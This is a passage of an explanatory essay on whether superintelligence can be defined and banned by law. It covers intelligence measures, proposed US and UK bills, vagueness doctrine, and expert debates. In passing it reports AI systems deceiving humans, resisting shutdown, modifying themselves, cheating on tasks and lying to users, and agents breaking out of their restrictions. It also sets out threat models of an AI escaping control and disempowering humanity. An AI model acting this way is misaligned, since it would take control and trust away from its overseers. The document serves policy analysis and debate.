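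Hutter later found a worse problem. The length of the shortest program depends on the programming language, or more precisely on the choice of a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. This choice hardly matters for many purposes, but Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that it can drastically change an agent's score. For example, a language can have a very short description of a world that behaves normally while the agent obeys some arbitrary rule, but never gives another reward once the agent breaks it. An agent that blindly follows the rule can then score close to the maximum, while AIXI, the theoretical agent that was supposed to be the most intelligent possible, can score close to the minimum. Leike and Hutter called the measure "entirely subjective".

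Others object to how environments are weighted. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) notes that the few environments with a complexity below 100 bits almost completely determine the score, even though almost all environments are more complex than that. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the link between intelligence and good decisions across many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor.

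So intelligence can be defined as a single number, contrary to what Kelly thought, but the number depends on how one weights the environments. The disagreement over Kelly's many dimensions then becomes a disagreement over weights. An agent that did better than another in every environment would score higher under any weights, which would settle the matter. But Leike and Hutter also proved that no agent beats another in every computable environment. However stupid an agent is, some computable environment rewards exactly what it does. "Better at everything" therefore makes sense only after someone has narrowed "everything" to tasks that people care about.

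### Six problems with AGI as a research goal

Another group of critics focuses on that choice of tasks. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) argues that intelligence, like health, is a concept with values built in, because calling a creature intelligent is partly a judgment about which abilities are worth having. It gives universal intelligence as an example of a definition that leaves those values unexamined. The paper's sixteen authors include Margaret Mitchell, who also co-wrote "Stochastic Parrots".

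They argue against treating AGI as the main goal of AI research. They describe six "traps" that make it harder to choose good goals, and argue that talk of AGI makes these traps worse. They mention superintelligence only in passing, as another term people disagree about because they want different things from AI, but most of the traps have a counterpart in a law against superintelligence.

| Trap | What the authors mean | Counterpart in a ban on superintelligence |
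|---|---|---|
| Illusion of consensus | People use one word and assume they share a goal | Signatories of the 2025 Statement disagreed about whether it was a ban at all |
| Supercharging bad science | Vague concepts produce claims that nobody can test | A developer could deny that its system was superintelligent, and nobody could prove otherwise |
| Presuming value-neutrality | A technical definition hides a choice of values | Someone has to decide which fields count |
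| Goal lottery | Money or luck selects the goal, not merit | Little, since a ban gives researchers nothing to chase |
| Generality debt | The word "general" postpones decisions about what a system is for | "Virtually all domains" postpones the decision about exceptions |
| Normalized exclusion | A few companies and disciplines set goals for everyone | Legislators might leave the definition to the companies |

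The goal lottery trap shows how much financial interests can shape a definition. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues cite reports that OpenAI and Microsoft agreed to treat AGI as achieved only when OpenAI's systems could generate at least $100 billion in profits. A legal definition would give companies a similar reason to push for wording that suited them.

Still, an argument against a goal does not necessarily count against a prohibition. Researchers who chase a badly defined goal waste money and fool themselves about their progress, whereas a badly defined ban stops the wrong projects or misses the ones it was meant to stop. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues also say that contested concepts are not inherently bad. They cite privacy, where disagreement about the meaning helps the concept adapt to new technology. Legislatures have passed many privacy laws without settling that disagreement.

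Blili-Hamelin and colleagues concede that better definitions of AGI might avoid some of the traps. Two years after denying that general intelligence exists, Chollet wrote a paper on how to define and measure it in computers, which he discussed in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *François Chollet*. He has since proposed that AGI will have arrived when nobody can devise tests that are easy for people but impossible for AI. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues doubt that such benchmarks do more good than harm, because researchers and the press turn them into races for the top score. Their first remedy is to name specific goals, and someone drafting a bill could similarly name specific abilities.

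### Power instead of intelligence

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, would drop the word "superintelligence". In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they called the concept "incoherent as usually conceptualized". By "normal" they mean that AI resembles earlier general-purpose technologies such as electricity and the internet, which changed societies profoundly, but over decades and under human control.

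Narayanan and Kapoor argue that what matters is power, the ability to change one's environment. Human power has grown enormously because people acquired knowledge and tools, while their brains have hardly changed. By that measure, modern humans are already "superintelligent" compared with their distant ancestors. Narayanan and Kapoor treat AI as one more tool, so they say an AI system should be compared with a person who also has AI. They see no useful sense in which the system is more intelligent than the person and their AI together.

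The comparison between people with AI and AI alone proves less than it seems to. Its proponents admit that in chess, a person paired with a machine can hardly do better than defer to it. The pair then matches the machine only because the person defers, so it would be odd to say the person controls the game. If military planning ever became like chess, people with AI would still be no weaker than AI alone, but the machines would be making the decisions.

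Narayanan and Kapoor answer that few important tasks are like chess. Most don't reward raw speed, and in many, chance limits what anybody can achieve. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple software, at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They would not count an experiment in which AI wins small donations to charity as a clear test of the prediction about persuasion, because people often give willingly. So the claim of incoherence again depends on a forecast. In a September 2025 guide in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they wrote more precisely that superintelligence is incoherent or impossible depending on the definition.

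*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that expects AI to overtake people within years, disputes this forecast. An observer in 1980 might have thought that professional pundits were as good as human forecasters could get. Researchers later identified "superforecasters" who did better, and then teams with software did better still, so the group sees no reason to think the current record will stand. In their guide, Narayanan and Kapoor replied that this misses their point, because better data and tools, including AI, can improve human forecasting too. That is a fair correction, but it leaves open whether humans or AI will improve more, and no argument about the meaning of "intelligence" can settle that.

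They describe the danger without using the word "superintelligence", as AI capabilities growing, AI systems gaining more and more power, and people losing control. They accept that capabilities will probably grow indefinitely, and think it doesn't matter whether these are humanlike or superhuman. This concedes a lot to the people who fear superintelligence. An AI that was better than everyone at hacking, strategy, persuasion and AI research might acquire great power without being superior in virtually every field.

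### Speed limits and resilience

Researchers who fear superintelligence mostly doubt that anyone could stop a sufficiently capable system from gaining power, so they concentrate on alignment, the attempt to make AI act as people intend. Narayanan and Kapoor would instead concentrate on preventing AI from gaining that power. They think there will be time to do this because a new method changes society only after researchers invent it, companies build products with it, people learn to use those products, and organisations and laws adjust.

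Different factors limit the speed of each stage. One company's tool for predicting sepsis did well in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals, partly because one of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. Failures like this make hospitals cautious. The program AlphaZero learned chess in hours by playing against itself, whereas self-driving cars needed more than two decades because mistakes on a real road can kill people. Factories gained little from electric power for nearly 40 years, until owners redesigned their buildings around production lines.

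The AI Futures Project replies that the boldest users set the pace, not hospitals. It mainly means AI companies, which can use a new model for AI research immediately. Narayanan and Kapoor do not think recursive self-improvement would lead to superintelligence even then, because the obstacles to building and using powerful systems lie largely outside the systems. They had also judged the field to be nowhere near such self-improvement, but they said in the guide that their view did not depend on that judgment.

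They favour resilience, which means preparing society to limit harm from any source and recover from it. This includes incident reporting, whistleblower protection, early-warning systems and better software defences. They reject nonproliferation, their term for limiting who can obtain powerful AI, for instance through licences or a ban on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. They argue that the knowledge needed to build it is already widespread and that training costs keep falling. They also argue that restrictions would leave much of the economy dependent on a few models, so one flaw could expose everybody, as happened when computer worms attacked Microsoft Windows in the 2000s.

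They admit that the two kinds of policy can conflict, since open models strengthen defenders but might release a superintelligence if one were possible. They recommend cautiously supporting openness and being ready to change course. In the guide, they added that if they are wrong, they are probably entirely wrong.

In 2026 Kapoor and Narayanan returned to the subject in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, a reply to the journalist Derek Thompson. Thompson thinks the most urgent disputes about AI policy are really about whether AI is normal, and he accepted their account of jobs but not of safety. They kept their position but clarified that slow adoption gives no protection against misuse, because an attacker doesn't have to wait for an organisation to change its habits. They wrote that the risk depends on whether a new ability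 helps attackers or defenders more. They expect a rough transition in which schools, hospitals and power grids face real risk. They accept that restricting the most advanced systems may help, but think it would do so for a few months at most, because open-weight models soon catch up. Any longer delay, they think, would require governments to license models and control what researchers publish.

Kapoor and Narayanan's preference for resilience over licences does not follow from the claim that superintelligence is incoherent. They oppose licences on grounds of cost and enforcement, and those objections would be just as strong if the concept were perfectly clear. Resilience suits harms from which a society can recover, such as the hacking of a hospital. People who fear a permanent loss of control are worried about a harm with no recovery, so they need to know whether the first failure would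 be small enough to learn from.

### Clear cases and doubtful ones

Garfinkel, Brundage and colleagues, including Max Tegmark, parodied the conceptual objection in *On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines*, published on 1 April 2017. They "proved" that no machine can ever be larger than a human. They argued that "human-level largeness" is meaningless because nobody has specified whether it refers to height, weight or volume. They also argued that no machine could be larger than that same machine and a human together. Narayanan and Kapoor later made a very similar argument in earnest about people with AI.

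The AI Futures Project used the parody in its reply to them. A snake 40 feet long and six inches wide may be neither larger nor smaller than a person, but a jumbo jet is larger. Similarly, there may be no answer to whether Mozart was smarter than Einstein, but both were smarter than a tree shrew. Anyone who refused to say so would make worse predictions about all three.

This refutes the strongest version of the objection. A concept with an unclear boundary can still have clear cases, and a machine that far outdid every expert in every science, trade and negotiation would be a clear case of superintelligence. The analogy with size is imperfect, though. A jumbo jet is bigger than a person by every ordinary measure, whereas machines have so far surpassed people in some abilities and lagged in others.

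A regulator would also meet the doubtful cases first. Developers improve their systems step by step, so the first system a ban ought to stop may surpass every scientist and programmer but still fail at tasks that most adults find easy. Its developer could argue, with some justification, that it was not superintelligent. If the regulator waited for a system that was indisputably superintelligent, the ban would come too late to prevent it. The ban therefore has to draw its line short of the clear cases, and the concept itself doesn't determine where.

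## The case that a ban on superintelligence cannot be written as workable law

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar tried to draw such a line in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Its two companion bills, S. 5493 in the Senate and H.R. 10538 in the House, are still in committee, according to Landes in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*. The Act's critics include people who want Congress to regulate AI strictly. Some of their complaints concern wording that a committee could quickly fix, while others would apply to any ban on superintelligence.

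### Two definitions in three weeks

Sanders and Casar announced the bill on 3 September 2026, before they released its text. A short summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defined artificial superintelligence as a system that "exhibits or can easily be modified to exhibit" abilities that match or exceed human cognitive performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks". A system would also count if it could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, "including by overthrowing or undermining the U.S. government". A press release from Sanders's office that day, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, set a higher standard by referring to systems that "surpass human intelligence".

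On 23 September, Sanders and Casar introduced the bill with another press release, which the Orlando Advocate reprinted as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*. Superintelligence was now defined as AI that "exceeds human cognitive performance and capabilities across most domains", or that could destroy or disempower humanity, including by overthrowing the federal government. The Associated Press, which received the bill before its release, also reported the wording as "exceeds" in its story for the Los Angeles Times.

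Dropping "match" is the biggest change, because a law with the first wording would have banned AGI under the name of superintelligence. The later wording still doesn't specify how far a system must exceed human performance, so a small lead would qualify, although Bostrom's definition requires superintelligence to exceed it "greatly".

The words "or tasks" were also risky, because a program can do hundreds of tasks within one field. The phrase about easy modification would have stopped a developer from avoiding the law by switching off a few abilities, but it might also have applied to the owner of a harmless model that someone else could retrain. "Undermining" a government takes far less than overthrowing one, so a program that spread convincing lies about an election might count.

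### Precursor traits and penalties

The bill also bans some systems that fall short of superintelligence. Del Schlangen, who analysed the text for Reason in November, reports that it lists six "precursor" traits, and describes such a trait as anything about a system that "could lead to" superintelligence. Five of them appear in Schlangen's article or in Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026):

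- the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate the process of artificial intelligence research and development"
- circumventing restrictions to hack into computers
- providing "uplift", meaning substantial help, to someone designing nuclear, chemical or biological weapons
- deceiving humans
- modifying its own functions

The sixth may be resisting shutdown, which the sponsors named among the dangerous abilities they wanted to prohibit.

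The bill would bar anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system that displays even one of these traits, and it counts purely internal use as deployment. Individuals would face up to 20 years in prison. Companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* explains as forced dissolution and loss of their charters.

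The criminal penalties also cover recklessness, so prosecutors would not have to prove that anyone broke the law on purpose. In US criminal law, recklessness generally means knowing about a substantial risk and going ahead anyway. The sponsors compare the prison terms to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. One federal law, on helping a foreign terrorist power's nuclear weapons programme, carries up to 20 years, but it requires wilful participation or knowing support.

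A recklessness standard gives companies a reason to test their models less for dangerous abilities, because thorough testing produces evidence that a company knew about the risk, and a company that tests little can more easily plead ignorance. A duty to test would reduce the problem, and the bill provides for federal monitoring of frontier models.

A separate provision of the bill would temporarily pause advanced AI development. Landes gives the trigger for the pause as 10^25 operations of training compute. Once the new Department of Artificial Intelligence had made safety rules, companies would have to submit plans before developing advanced systems and get approval before releasing them to the public.

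### Applying the bill to a current model

OpenAI released its Astra model on the day Sanders and Casar announced the bill. Astra is a good test case for the bill because OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it could be powerful enough to qualify as AGI (Axios, *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*, 2026).

Under the wording of 3 September, Astra is an AI system, so a court would next have to decide which humans to compare it with. If the standard is a typical adult, Astra surely matches that person across a broad range of tasks, including programming, translation and answering legal questions. If the standard is a leading expert in each field, the case is harder to make, but "a broad range" doesn't mean every field, so a prosecutor could pick the fields in which Astra does best. Brockman's remark would help the prosecutor under either standard.

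Under the wording of 23 September, matching people is no longer enough to make a system illegal, and the prosecutor has to cover most domains instead of choosing favourable ones. Astra would probably still be illegal if compared with a typical adult, since few adults know much chemistry, law and Portuguese, but it would probably be legal if compared with leading experts. The answer would also depend on whether the list of domains included practical work such as calming a frightened patient.

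Under the first precursor trait, the court would have to decide what counts as automating "the process" of AI research, regardless of how Astra compares with people. If automating part of the work is enough, Astra is illegal, and perhaps so is much older software that tests different neural network settings overnight. If the model has to do the whole job, Astra is probably legal, as is every later model until one can run a laboratory without people. By then, recursive self-improvement might be under way.

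| Test | Against a typical adult | Against leading experts |
|---|---|---|
| 3 September: match or exceed, broad range | Illegal | Probably illegal |
| 23 September: exceed, most domains | Probably illegal | Probably legal |
| First trait, if part of AI research is enough | Illegal | Illegal |
| First trait, if it means all of AI research | Probably legal | Probably legal |

The alternative test, greatly accelerating research, has a similar difficulty. In November METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the acceleration came from using AI in research. That would mean AI had raised the pace of improvement by more than 50%. Lawyers could dispute whether an increase of that size counts as "greatly" accelerating research.

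Schlangen concludes that, by the sponsors' own account, the bill would outlaw AI that frontier laboratories develop today. The sponsors wrote in their second press release that AI models "can automate research to build smarter AI" and can hack into computers. This makes the public argument over "match" and "exceed" less important than it seemed. A system that outperformed people across most domains would almost certainly show one of the six traits first, so in practice the traits would determine what is legal.

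They would also prolong the temporary pause, because a model that displayed a listed trait would still be illegal after the new department had written its rules. The sponsors answer that the department would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities. That might work for some capabilities, but it is hard to see how a developer could remove the ability to do AI research, which is largely programming and mathematics, and leave a model that was still good at both.

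### Vagueness in US criminal law

US courts can strike down a criminal law for being too vague, because the Constitution forbids the government to take away anyone's liberty without due process of law. In *Kolender v. Lawson* (1983), the Supreme Court struck down a California law that required people who loitered or wandered on the streets to show "credible and reliable" identification when police asked. Police had detained or arrested Edward Lawson under it about 15 times in two years. The law set no standard for what was credible, so that was left to each officer. The Court held that ordinary people must be able to understand what a criminal law forbids, and that the law must not encourage arbitrary or discriminatory enforcement.

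*Johnson v. United States* (2015) concerned a law that gave longer sentences to people with three earlier convictions for violent felonies, which included any crime involving "a serious potential risk of physical injury to another". Judges had to ignore what the defendant had done, imagine the ordinary version of the crime and estimate its risk. The Court found this too uncertain because nobody knew how to estimate the risk or how much of it was enough. It also rejected the argument that a vague provision survives if some conduct clearly falls within it. So supporters of a ban can't save a vague definition just by pointing out that a machine better than everyone at everything would obviously meet it.

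In *Sessions v. Dimaya* (2018), the government tried to deport James Dimaya, a permanent resident with two burglary convictions, under a similar clause in immigration law. It argued that this clause was more precise and that deportation, as a civil matter, called for a looser test. The Court applied the strict test because deportation is a severe penalty, and struck the clause down by five votes to four. Developers could expect the strict test too, because twenty years in prison is also a severe penalty.

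The phrase "could lead to" in the Sanders and Casar bill has both of the defects that the Supreme Court found in the law at issue in *Johnson*. A court would have to predict how one ability might develop into superintelligence, which nobody has observed, and the phrase sets no minimum probability or time period. This matters most if the bill's six traits are only examples, because someone could then go to prison over a trait that Congress never mentioned. If the list is complete, the phrase only explains why those traits are on it.

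The general definition has a better chance of surviving. It leaves out the human standard and the list of domains, but a jury would apply it to an actual model and its test results rather than to an imaginary crime. In *Johnson*, the Court said it did not doubt the constitutionality of laws that apply a standard such as "substantial risk" to what someone actually did. Congress could also let the new department publish the domains and tests in advance. It already lets the attorney general add drugs to the list of controlled substances, and in *Touby v. United States* (1991) the Court upheld the power to do so temporarily.

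### Clear wording that covers too much

Overbreadth is a different fault, and courts do much less about it, so Congress has to fix it. A rule against possessing any AI that deceives humans is fairly easy to understand, but it would also cover a program that bluffs at poker. Unless a law restricts speech or some other protected right, Congress may usually forbid more than it needs to, and a defendant who plainly broke the rule can't escape by showing that it was unwise.

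| Wording | Main fault | Possible repair |
|---|---|---|
| "could lead to" superintelligence | Vague if the list is only illustrative | Make the list complete |
| exceeds humans "across most domains" | Vague, with no human standard or list | Name the standard, the domains and the tests |
| "greatly accelerate" AI research | Vague, with no amount or starting point | Set both |
| "automate" AI research | Vague about part or whole; overbroad if part is enough | Specify which work, without human direction |
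| deceiving humans | Mostly clear but overbroad | Limit it to deceiving operators or safety testers |
| modifying its own functions | Overbroad, since ordinary software updates itself | Limit it to changes that evade human control |
| possessing or funding | Clear but overbroad | Exempt safety research and passive investors |

(The entries on deception and self-modification assume that the statutory wording is about as broad as Roll Call's description of it.)

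Prosecutors would probably ignore the poker program. But a law that makes every frontier developer a criminal and relies on officials to choose which ones to charge gives those officials much the same power as the policemen who kept stopping Lawson. An administration could prosecute a company that had criticised it and leave a friendly one alone. Clear wording would not prevent that if the law still covered every developer.

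### The critics' objections

Schlangen's broadest complaint in Reason is that the bill bans systems for what they could do rather than for harm they have done. This is weak by itself, because governments ban the private possession of nerve gas for the same reason, and few people think they should wait until someone releases it. The narrower complaint is stronger: the bill mentions recursive self-improvement only once and does not define it. In November Casar said that a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement should be a priority for the new Congress, and that some Republicans might support it. When asked how such a ban would work, he pointed to the existing bill. The first trait it lists is related to recursive self-improvement but different, since a model could speed up research enormously while people still chose every experiment, so a separate bill would need its own definition.

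Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has long criticised exaggerated claims about AI, told the Senate in 2023 that the country needed an AI agency, and he can see arguments for a pause of several years. But in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Marcus (2026) opposed the bill on the day it was announced. He objected that a permanent ban on all research into superhuman AI was too broad, and that a unilateral ban would leave the United States behind. He also made the distraction argument, that the bill neglected current risks.

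Marcus added that the bill was naive about benchmarking and would let authoritarians "play games with the rules". He didn't elaborate, but the applications to Astra show that whoever chose the tests and the human standard could make the same model legal or illegal. He preferred wording by Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, under which narrow tools could continue, as could systems well below the frontier in programming, hacking and autonomy. Developers could build more capable systems only after demonstrating "with high assurance to a capable independent authority" that they had sufficient alignment, control and oversight. Marcus liked this because it gives companies a standard to meet, whereas only another act of Congress could lift a permanent ban.

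Daniel Castro, president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank, objected to the aim of a ban rather than its drafting. In a statement from ITIF (2026), he called banning advances in AI "a profound mistake", because more capable systems could speed up medical and scientific research, raise productivity and lower costs for families. If he is right, a clear ban would be worse than a vague one, because it would be easier to enforce. But his argument needs an estimate of the danger to weigh against those benefits, since they wouldn't persuade someone who thinks superintelligence would probably kill everybody.

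Another early attack, Townhall's *Bernie Sanders’ War on Big Tech Just Became Their Perfect Ad Campaign* (2026), claimed that the definition could in theory cover the software in basic computers and smartphones. The claim has some merit, because a phone beats people at arithmetic, navigation and remembering telephone numbers, but a court would probably expect "cognitive performance" across a broad range to involve more than that. The article also described current AI as narrow tools, essentially huge "if-then" trees, and said that anything like an autonomous agent was decades away. That description is hard to reconcile with its warning of an enormously broad ban, and Astra is much more general than a phone's calculator.

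Marcus, Castro and Townhall were responding to the announcement of 3 September, when the standard was still "match or exceed". The later wording partly answers the complaint about ordinary software, but it does not address Castro's objection or Marcus's objection about permanence.

Some people who share the sponsors' fears also withheld their support. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the Alliance for Secure AI, told Roll Call that Sanders and Casar deserved credit for taking superintelligence seriously, but that his group wanted "a more measured approach".

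### The sponsors' replies

Casar said the bill would not pause all AI systems, and spoke warmly of possible medical breakthroughs. He also said no other industry relies on voluntary commitments based on its own tolerance for risk. Sanders dismissed the charge of alarmism, saying that being "asleep at the wheel" would be worse, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. The two sponsors presented the bill as a starting point for regulation, so it is reasonable to expect some rough drafting.

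They respond to the complaint about unilateral action by saying that the bill would direct the government to seek a worldwide ban through agreements with other countries and export controls. Sanders pointed out that Ronald Reagan negotiated nuclear limits with Mikhail Gorbachev. But the pause would begin at home without waiting for any agreement, so this only partly answers Marcus.

The sponsors have a better argument in the companies' own promises. Their first press release quotes promises by Meta to "stop development" and by OpenAI to "halt further development" if their systems became too dangerous to operate without adequate safeguards. Anthropic made a similar commitment in 2023. Companies that promise to stop at some point must believe they can recognise it, so they can hardly tell Congress that no such point exists. But they can reasonably object to prison terms for misjudging it, because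 a company that sets its own limit can revise it when a test turns out to be misleading.

The Los Angeles Times reported that several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, thought that superintelligence might turn out extremely well or extremely badly, and that people shouldn't gamble on which. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind who was speaking for himself, thought the current path would most likely lead to an existential catastrophe. These are reasons to want a ban, but they don't help a judge decide whether Astra exceeds human performance across most domains.

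### The UK bill and bans defined by their outcome

Alex Sobel introduced his British bill on 8 September with support from several parties. Andrea Miotti runs ControlAI, which drafted the bill, and calls it the first in the world to prohibit superintelligence. Miotti writes in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* that the bill would also require the UK to champion an international agreement. ControlAI has also given members of the US Congress a draft that would prohibit superintelligence but allow other AI development, including for defence. Miotti thinks merely slowing down would do nothing about the risk of extinction.

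ControlAI's approach avoids much of the overbreadth in the Sanders and Casar bill, which combines a ban with a general pause. But it also makes the definition more important, because without a pause developers can keep working on any system that falls outside it. Miotti's description of superintelligence as swarms of autonomous AI systems "powerful enough to outcompete humanity, and which no human can control" conveys what he fears well but would be a poor definition of a crime.

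A ban worded like Miotti's description defines the forbidden thing by its outcome. A company that sincerely believes people will be able to control the model it is training has no reason to stop. If the company is wrong, it finds out after the system exists. The authorities can then prosecute, but the law was supposed to prevent the system from existing, and by then the system may have copied itself or been stolen. Sanders's office complained that OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover that its agents had broken out of their restrictions in July, and a superintelligence could presumably do a lot in that time.

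Heavier penalties wouldn't help much, since they deter only people who expect to break the law. Prosecutors would also have trouble proving that a system could disempower humanity. Nobody can safely test this directly, so a jury would have to infer it from smaller tests, such as how well the system hacks or persuades. Prosecutors couldn't wait for the harm to occur, because the courts might not survive it. The same difficulty affects the part of the Sanders and Casar definition that covers systems able to destroy or disempower humanity.

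British judges could do less than American ones about a badly worded ban, because they can't strike down an Act of Parliament for vagueness. They can interpret it narrowly or declare it incompatible with the European Convention on Human Rights, which requires states to define crimes clearly, but the Act stays in force until Parliament or ministers change it. The bill is unlikely to reach the courts.

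The American bill includes precursor traits so that the government can act before a system is able to overpower anyone, but some existing models already have the forbidden abilities. A later threshold, such as the ability to automate all of AI research, would exempt those models but bring back the risk of acting too late. Better drafting can remove "could lead to" and exempt the poker program, but it can't remove this trade-off, because nobody knows how much time would pass between the first model with a worrying ability and one that people could not control.

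Requiring permission in advance, as in Aguirre's wording, shifts the burden of proof to the developer. Before building a system, the developer would have to present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is acceptably safe. Regulators would not need to show that the system would be superintelligent. "High assurance" and "sufficient" control are no more precise than "most domains", but a company unsure what the terms mean could apply and get an answer without anyone risking prison. If no developer could make a convincing safety case, the requirement would amount to a ban. The law would still have to specify which projects need permission, clearly enough for a company to tell before training began.

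## The case for acting on superintelligence before it is precisely defined

Many researchers who want governments to act on superintelligence admit that the word is loosely defined. Malo Bourgon, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), told the podcast Clearer Thinking that people want a crisp definition and that he doesn't think there is a standard one. He roughly defines superintelligence as an AI that beats any human at every cognitive task, and probably all humans combined. He and others think the danger is serious enough to act on without a standard definition.

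### Why they expect to lose control

The case for acting early starts with how developers make AI. Programmers write ordinary software line by line, but AI developers let a computer adjust billions of numbers until the model performs well, and nobody can read the model's goals from those numbers. Miotti (2026), in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, quotes Dario Amodei's estimate that people understand perhaps 3% of what happens inside AI models. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from MIRI, add that developers still can't stop their models from cheating on tasks and lying to users. Solving those problems should be far easier than giving a superintelligence aims that people can live with.

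A superintelligence wouldn't have to hate people to harm them. Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) with Eliezer Yudkowsky, told Clearer Thinking that if AI systems don't care about people and use the world's resources for their own ends, people tend to die as a side effect. Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, compares a person in charge of a superintelligence to a fern in charge of General Motors. The company's bylaws might require everyone to do what the fern wants, but the fern couldn't follow what the company was doing, let alone correct it. The comparison is a little unfair, because people would have designed the system they were trying to control. Aguirre has some hope that a system built by quite different methods could have provable safety properties.

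These researchers differ in how certain they are. Yudkowsky and Soares think a superintelligence built with anything like current techniques would kill everyone. In 2023, Yoshua Bengio estimated a 20% chance of a catastrophic outcome, according to Scher and colleagues. That year he and Geoffrey Hinton signed a statement that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. Stuart Russell told a Senate hearing that nobody understood how to control AGI with certainty, and asked for basic safety requirements that could adapt as the risks grew, according to CHAI's *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing* (2023).

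A critical review in Lawfare lists three questions Yudkowsky and Soares leave open in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before the first superhuman system. But people can agree with their conclusion without being as certain of it. A reviewer on the forum LessWrong, in *Book Review*, would add "probably" to the book's title and still thinks it highly unwise to build superintelligence under present conditions.

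### Tegmark against Ball

On 21 November 2025 the podcast Doom Debates released *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*, a long debate hosted by Liron Shapira. Ball had helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. Shapira asked both men whether governments should ban superintelligence until its developers met the two conditions in the 2025 Statement.

Ball began by arguing that a law would have to define superintelligence and that any definition would end up banning things people want. He imagined a system that had solved the outstanding problems in mathematics, sped up several sciences, including AI research, and outperformed everyone at programming and legal reasoning. He expected such a system by about 2030 and did not think it would pose the danger Tegmark feared.

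Tegmark replied that the law needn't define superintelligence. A company would be barred from releasing a powerful system until it convinced independent experts that the system would not, for instance, teach terrorists to make biological weapons or overthrow the US government. He complained that an American restaurant needs an inspection before it opens, whereas a company could legally release a superintelligence without asking anyone.

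Ball correctly pointed out that this was a licensing scheme, not a ban. The Statement calls for a prohibition on development, but in the debate Tegmark mostly defended a test before release. The difference matters because a system able to escape human control might do so while its developer was still testing it. Aguirre addresses this by requiring the strongest guarantees before development begins.

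Ball and Tegmark then disagreed about learning from mistakes. Ball said Americans usually try out a technology, deal with the harm through lawsuits and write standards once they have experience. He thought standards written beforehand tend to be unrealistic. Tegmark agreed about cars, which got seat belts after many people had died, but thought nobody should learn about hydrogen bombs that way. When Ball said an AI company would be liable for any deaths, Tegmark asked whom it would pay if everyone was extinct. Ball conceded that lawsuits work badly for disasters that cost more than a company owns. This was Tegmark's best argument, because it applies to any technology whose first serious accident could kill everyone, whatever people call the technology.

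Ball's best argument was that AI threatens so many established businesses and professions that plenty of them would want to use a licensing body to block it. He said he wouldn't worry much about the results if the Supreme Court had to vote on whether each new model was likely to take over the world. But a panel of unions and other interest groups, told to consider jobs as well, might reject a model that would do a great deal of good. Tegmark answered that he would gladly start with one light requirement, a quantitative case that a system won't overthrow the government. That would meet much of the objection if the mandate stayed narrow, but Ball doubted that it would in a democracy.

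When asked for probabilities, Ball put the chance that AI takes over and kills large numbers of people at around 0.01%. Tegmark put the chance of losing control at over 90% if governments did nothing. Shapira concluded that their policies followed from these estimates.

### Starting from a broad purpose

Tegmark also said that the vagueness of the Statement was "not a bug, but a feature". He gave the example of the law against child pornography, where people agreed that they wanted a ban before experts had settled what age counted or what the material had to show. American legal history supports his point, since Congress first set the age at 16 in 1977 and raised it to 18 in 1984. But the police already had actual cases to examine, which is not yet possible with superintelligence.

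The Clean Air Act is a closer precedent. Congress told the Environmental Protection Agency to set standards that protect public health with "an adequate margin of safety", and left it to decide how much ozone is too much. In *Whitman v. American Trucking Associations* (2001), the Supreme Court unanimously held that this instruction was specific enough. Congress could similarly tell an agency to keep AI systems under human control and let it choose the tests. That agency would have a harder job, because scientists can measure ozone and count hospital admissions, but an AI regulator would have no record of what happens when people lose control of a superintelligence. Since a Supreme Court decision in 2024, judges also no longer defer to an agency merely because a law is ambiguous, so Congress would have to explicitly give the agency the power to define superintelligence.

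Alex Sobel has introduced a bill of this kind in Britain. ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill* credits a parliamentary lawyer, Daniel Greenberg, with helping to write it. The text, ControlAI's *UK ASI Security Bill*, covers any AI system that can seriously damage national security through its ability to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective relevant human authorities". This definition makes no comparison with human intelligence, and it is much closer to what people fear than "smarter than all humans". But it may cover too much, because ordinary hacking tools can break into police computers, which could be said to circumvent the authorities.

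An amendment Sobel proposed to another bill has a narrower definition. According to ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*, it covers systems that can "autonomously compromise national security, escape human oversight, and upend international stability". A system would have to be capable of all three. The definition probably matters less here, because the amendment would let a minister shut down data centres during an emergency, when the minister could judge events as well as the model.

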